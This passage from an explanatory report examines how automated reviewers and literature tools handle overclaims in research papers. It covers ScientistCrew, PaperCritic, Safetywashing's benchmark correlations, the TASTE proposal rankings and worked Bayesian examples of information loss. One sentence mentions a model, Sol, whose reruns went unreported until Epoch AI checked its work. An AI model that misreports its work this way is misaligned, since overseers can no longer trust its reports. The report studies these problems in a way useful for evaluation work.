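On the real papers, only three of the original auditor's 27 warnings were about a sentence that people had marked as an overclaim. Nguyen and Bagci then required the ledger to list what a study had not tested. They write in their abstract that ScientistCrew "now catches" claims broader than the study. But the revised auditor still missed one of the five such claims, and Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing which sentences people had marked.

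The planted errors were probably easier to find because most of them contradicted something else in the paper. Nguyen and Bagci left all the numbers unchanged, so a false claim of significance could conflict with the results table. The real overclaims went only slightly beyond the evidence. One paper stated that label noise (wrong answers in the training data) lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. Nothing in the paper contradicted this claim, and it reads like a fair summary.

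The ledger made such sentences harder to catch. In one draft, the auditor approved a similar sentence about linear classifiers after matching it to a supported claim about logistic regression. The auditor flagged the sentence when it read the finished paper without the ledger. Three of the five real overclaims came from papers that ScientistCrew had already checked, so an auditor had missed them once before.

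The auditor found nine of the 11 different overclaims and missed two, both real. If the misses were random, both would be real overclaims 18% of the time, so these numbers alone can't establish that planted errors are easier to find. The auditor's handling of the logistic regression claim is better evidence because it shows how a real overclaim got through.

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) avoid planted errors by training a small model on criticisms of real papers. They collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions, 62% from human reviewers and the rest from a language model. GPT-5.4 accepted a criticism as good if its premises were correct and it raised at least a moderate concern that a main claim or its central evidence might not hold. Only 27% passed, and 45% failed because their premises were wrong or uncertain.

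During training, PaperCritic wrote a list of criticisms for each paper and received a reward of

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of its criticisms that were good and R is the share of the known good criticisms that it found. If a paper has ten known problems and the model raises only one of them, P is 1 and R is 0.1, so the reward is only 0.18. If it makes ten criticisms, half of them good, and finds five of the known problems, the reward is 0.5. The model therefore gains little from making one safe point or from listing every possible complaint.

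Ryu and colleagues report that PaperCritic outperformed the general-purpose models they compared it with, including Gemini 3 Flash, on other ICLR submissions. GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded this test, so PaperCritic may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 rates highly, although its advantage held with a different grader. GPT-5.4's labels agreed with those of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (correlations of 0.62 and 0.60), but that check covered only seven papers.

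The team also removed criticisms that cited outside work. A reviewer who points out a weak baseline often has to cite the stronger method, so PaperCritic may have had few examples of that problem to learn from. It also reads only the paper, so it could not have found Sol's unreported reruns, which Epoch AI discovered by checking the model's work.

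## Automated review of alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A group choosing an alignment method to work on can ask an AI tool to search the literature and rank the options, and may never read most of the papers itself. If the abstracts contain spin, the group could spend months on a method because of how its authors described it.

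### From a question to a ranked list

Tools differ, but an automated literature review usually has about five stages. Suppose the group asks for methods that make language models less deceptive.

| Stage | What the tool does | How spin can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds papers that match the question | "Reduces deception in language models" matches better than a precise account of two tests on one small model |
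| Screening | Reads titles and abstracts and discards papers that look irrelevant or weak | A modest abstract can make a sound paper look weak |
| Extraction | Records each paper's methods and findings | The tool may record the authors' conclusion as if it were a result |
| Synthesis | Combines the findings into a summary | Qualifiers disappear, and several overclaims can look like agreement |
| Ranking | Orders the methods by how promising they seem | Bold wording can count in a method's favour |

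Mistakes in screening are the hardest to undo, especially when the tool discards a good paper because its abstract was cautious, since no later stage will recover it. If an overclaim gets a weak paper through, the tool may still detect the problem in the full text.

There appears to be no published test of a literature-review tool on alignment papers. The nearest equivalent, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), compares AI tools with a published human review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. Two of the three tools proposed future research similar to what the human reviewers had proposed. The paper still advises researchers to judge each article's importance themselves, check whether older articles or some publishers' journals are missing, and verify the claims in an AI-written synthesis one by one instead of editing it like a draft.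 For alignment, they would also need to check for missing blog and forum posts, because researchers publish some of their work there.

The choice of papers can change a review's slant. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had a language model review a topic they knew well, first from papers it had selected and then from papers they had selected. The first review was "mainstream, technocratic, politically neutral", while the second was critical and paid attention to power. The researchers had deliberately included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, so the difference doesn't prove that the model chose badly. But someone who read only the first review would not have known what was missing.

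### Abstracts, discussions and conclusions

Screening relies on abstracts, so it matters whether authors make stronger claims there than in the rest of the paper. Thelwall compared the two using articles from eight journals published by MDPI, in fields from agronomy to the humanities. GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, read each full article, identified its main result, and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed that result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The model rated all three sections for 14,149 articles.

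In six of the eight journals, claims were most cautious in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, claims were similarly strong in all three sections. The strongest claims were sometimes in the abstract and sometimes in the conclusion, so a tool that reads only those two sections could miss the authors' most careful account of their result.

The model rated all three sections in one response, with the whole article in its context. Its ratings therefore describe how the sections are worded. They don't show what a model would conclude from the abstract alone. Another team could test that by giving one copy of the model only the abstract and another only the discussion.

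One model from one developer did all the judging. Thelwall considers a comparison with human readers unnecessary because the question was how language models interpret the text. That is reasonable if the aim is only to show that a model can read the sections differently, but the gap might not appear with another model. None of the eight journals specializes in machine learning. A cautious discussion section isn't necessarily the accurate one, since authors may add routine caveats there to satisfy reviewers.

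### When "alignment" means general ability

A tool can extract a result correctly and still misfile it if the authors' label is misleading. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether benchmarks that researchers present as measures of safety mostly measure general ability. The title refers to passing work off as safety research when it does little specifically for safety. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that people prefer its answers, and announce progress on alignment.

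The team began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. That sum was each model's capabilities score, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table.

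For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capabilities scores. This compares two rankings of the same n models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

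Ren and colleagues took two benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, as standard measures of alignment. Both test whether people, or a model imitating their preferences, like a chatbot's answers. MT-Bench had a correlation of 0.787 with capabilities, and Chatbot Arena had 0.621. Ren and colleagues regard anything below 0.4 as low. They describe both correlations as high "even by the standards of capabilities metrics", but the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so only MT-Bench exceeds that standard. Chatbot Arena's correlation is also uncertain, with a range of about 0.3 to 0.8, because it is based on at most 26 models.

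Two scores can be correlated across models without one causing the other. For example, companies that spend more on training may also spend more on making their models behave well, which would raise both scores. To find out whether a particular method improves alignment, researchers need to compare models of similar ability with and without it.

Another argument is that alignment needs separate work however strong the correlation is, because a model's abilities may carry over to new situations while its goals don't. A more capable model could then pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Ren and colleagues reply that if such failures persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. This is a good criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that alignment research as a whole is only capability research under another name.

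The models in the analysis, such as Llama 3 70B, are long out of date, and the correlations may have changed. Gringras and Salahshoor call the analysis the closest precedent for their own audit and say it compared claims about safety with the evidence behind them. That overstates what it measured, because the team compared benchmark scores and did not count claims in papers. The analysis shows how authors could present a gain in ability as a gain in safety, but not how often they do.

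An automated review is more useful if it records what a paper measured as well as what the authors call it. A safety group that read "improves alignment" would make very different decisions from one that read "raises MT-Bench scores."

### Judging which safety research is worth doing

Even with accurate summaries, a tool has to decide which method deserves attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a closely related skill, choosing between proposals for AI safety research, to learn how close models are to doing parts of that research themselves. The proposals had no results yet to check the ideas against.

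Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart.

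The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. The team estimated that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's score is at the top of that range. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be about a 40% chance that the best one reached 60%. That chance is a rough estimate because each model's score is an average over several versions of the test. There is some evidence of skill, since Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other 18 models scored clearly above or below chance.

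The human figure needs equal care because it applies only to pairs of proposals that were unusually easy to tell apart. Before selecting those pairs, Baig and colleagues measured how often the researchers agreed about proposals written for the same question. The table compares each researcher with the two who had not taken part in the same discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
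|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed no more often than expected by chance, even after discussion. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for strongly confident judgements after discussion, which were 65 of 353. The 77% comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models worked alone. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that models can't yet replace experienced researchers on the clearest cases. For most proposals, there may be no agreed ranking for a model to match, and agreement among experts wouldn't prove them right.

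Two of the models' weaknesses are relevant to literature tools. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A literature tool nearly always receives the user's question, so it might rank a paper whose abstract echoes that question above a better paper.

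Models have struggled with other kinds of judgement too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Good writing can also hide a weak idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read research published up to 2025 and propose follow-up research. Experts compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which ideas came from AI. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Published papers have an advantage on that second measure because researchers tend to abandon ideas that fail. Still, a tool that judged these proposals partly on how well they read would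 rate them too highly.

Choosing a better target for the ranking is difficult. *TastyBench* had models compare summaries of papers and predict which papers would gain citations faster, and the models did badly. Its developers also suspect that citations are a poor measure of research quality. At ICLR, papers with bolder framing tend to get more citations, so a tool trained to predict citations might learn to favour bold abstracts.

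Automated reviewers can also be judged by how well they predict conference acceptance. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a reviewer that uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews of a paper and combine them. Tested against real decisions on ICLR papers, it had a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing scores 50%. The reviewer predicts decisions about as well as people do, but people are not very consistent. When two committees reviewed the same NeurIPS submissions in 2021, their agreement had an F1 score of 0.49. Combining five reviews evens out random differences but doesn't remove a bias that all five share, such as being swayed by a confident abstract.

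None of these tests varied the wording while keeping the research the same. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) would make such a test possible. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals rebuilt from ICLR submissions, with the human reviewers' ratings of how sound the research was. Someone could rewrite each proposal in bolder and more cautious language and see whether a model's ranking changed.

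### How much a strong claim tells the reader

An invented example shows what spin could do to a group's priorities. Suppose 30% of new alignment methods work well. Authors make a strong claim in 90% of the abstracts about those methods and in 50% of the abstracts about the rest. The probability that a method works well, given a strong claim, is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 = 44%

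A strong claim is therefore useful evidence, since it raises the probability from 30% to 44%. Suppose a summarizer turns half of the cautious claims into strong ones, whether or not the method works. The table covers 1,000 methods.

| | Work well | Don't work well | Share that work well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claim in the abstract | 270 | 350 | 44% |
| Cautious claim in the abstract | 30 | 350 | 8% |
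| Strong claim in the summary | 285 | 525 | 35% |
| Cautious claim in the summary | 15 | 175 | 8% |

A group that tests 50 methods with strong claims would find about 22 good ones if it chose from the abstracts and about 18 if it chose from the summaries.

A reader who knows that the summarizer turns some cautious claims into strong ones can correctly lower the estimate from 44% to 35%, but can't tell which 190 of the 810 strong summaries came from cautious abstracts. The reader would want to set those 190 aside, since only 8% of their methods work well, but the summaries make cautious and strong claims look the same. If the summarizer had instead made every claim two points stronger on a 0-to-10 scale, the reader could subtract two points and recover the original strength of each claim.

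Information theory measures this loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Before summarizing, the strength of the claim in this example carries about 0.12 bits of information about whether a method works. Afterwards, it carries about 0.05. If the summarizer made every cautious claim strong, all the summaries would sound equally strong and their wording would carry no information. The probability that a given method works would then be 30%, the same as before reading its summary.

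Adding too many hedges causes a similar problem. Recent GPT models often soften authors' claims when asked to check them. If a summarizer softened half of the strong claims, 165 of the 300 good methods would have cautious summaries, though only 30 had cautious abstracts. A group that skipped methods with cautious summaries would miss more than half of the good ones.

All these numbers depend on the assumptions. If almost every author made strong claims, readers would learn little from the abstracts, and there would be less information for a summarizer to lose. Real groups also consider other evidence, such as who did the work and whether anyone has repeated it.

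There is little direct evidence that spin changes what people choose to research. In the 2014 experiment, spin made cancer clinicians more interested in reading the full article, but its apparent effect on their interest in another trial could have been due to chance. Nobody appears to have tracked both the abstracts a research group read and the projects it then started.

### Ways to keep the missing information

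The most obvious remedy is to have the tool read full papers, including the discussion, where authors are often more careful, and the appendix, where the research group in the earlier invented example mentioned its forty settings. Full texts reduced overstatement in Singha Roy and colleagues' test of research agents, but worked much better alongside instructions to match claims to evidence. Full texts also contain the authors' interpretation alongside the results, and a reader won't recognize a weak baseline without knowing that a better method exists.

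A tool could reduce the influence of the authors' interpretation by extracting the results before it reads any of their conclusions. One model would receive only the methods and results and write down the conclusions they support. A second would compare those conclusions with the abstract and report any differences. This approach goes further than detect-then-judge prompting, in which the model has already read the authors' conclusion when it looks for spin. It still relies on the results the authors chose to report, and there seems to be no direct test of whether it reduces the effect of spin.

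The third option is to store scope and uncertainty in separate fields instead of leaving them as words in a sentence, where a later rewrite can easily drop them. A record of the invented reasoning paper might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models tested | One small model |
| Compared with | Existing method on default settings; the new method had forty settings tried |
| Main result | Average of 55% against 54% on five benchmarks |
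| Uncertainty | Retraining moves the average by about 1.5 points |
| Not tested | Larger models |
| Authors' claim | "Improves reasoning in language models" |

An alignment record should also state whether the method changed the model's general ability. The tool should copy the names of the tested models exactly, because broader terms can hide an overclaim. ScientistCrew's auditor, for example, approved the term "linear classifiers", which hid one. Empty fields are also useful because they show what the paper didn't report, while a fluent summary usually doesn't. A person still needs to compare some of the records with the papers, because the tool can itself introduce claim drift.

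These remedies recover different amounts of information. In the example with 1,000 methods, a field that preserved the authors' level of confidence would bring the chance that a strongly claimed method works well back to 44%, but no higher, because the authors' wording is only a rough guide to how well a method works. Checking the results could do better. If a check approved 80% of the good methods and 20% of the others, an approved method would have a 63% chance of working well.

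Separate fields take little enough effort to use for every paper, while careful reading of results makes most sense for methods a group might adopt. The group should also read a random sample of the papers the tool discarded. Otherwise it cannot tell how many good methods it lost because their abstracts were cautious.
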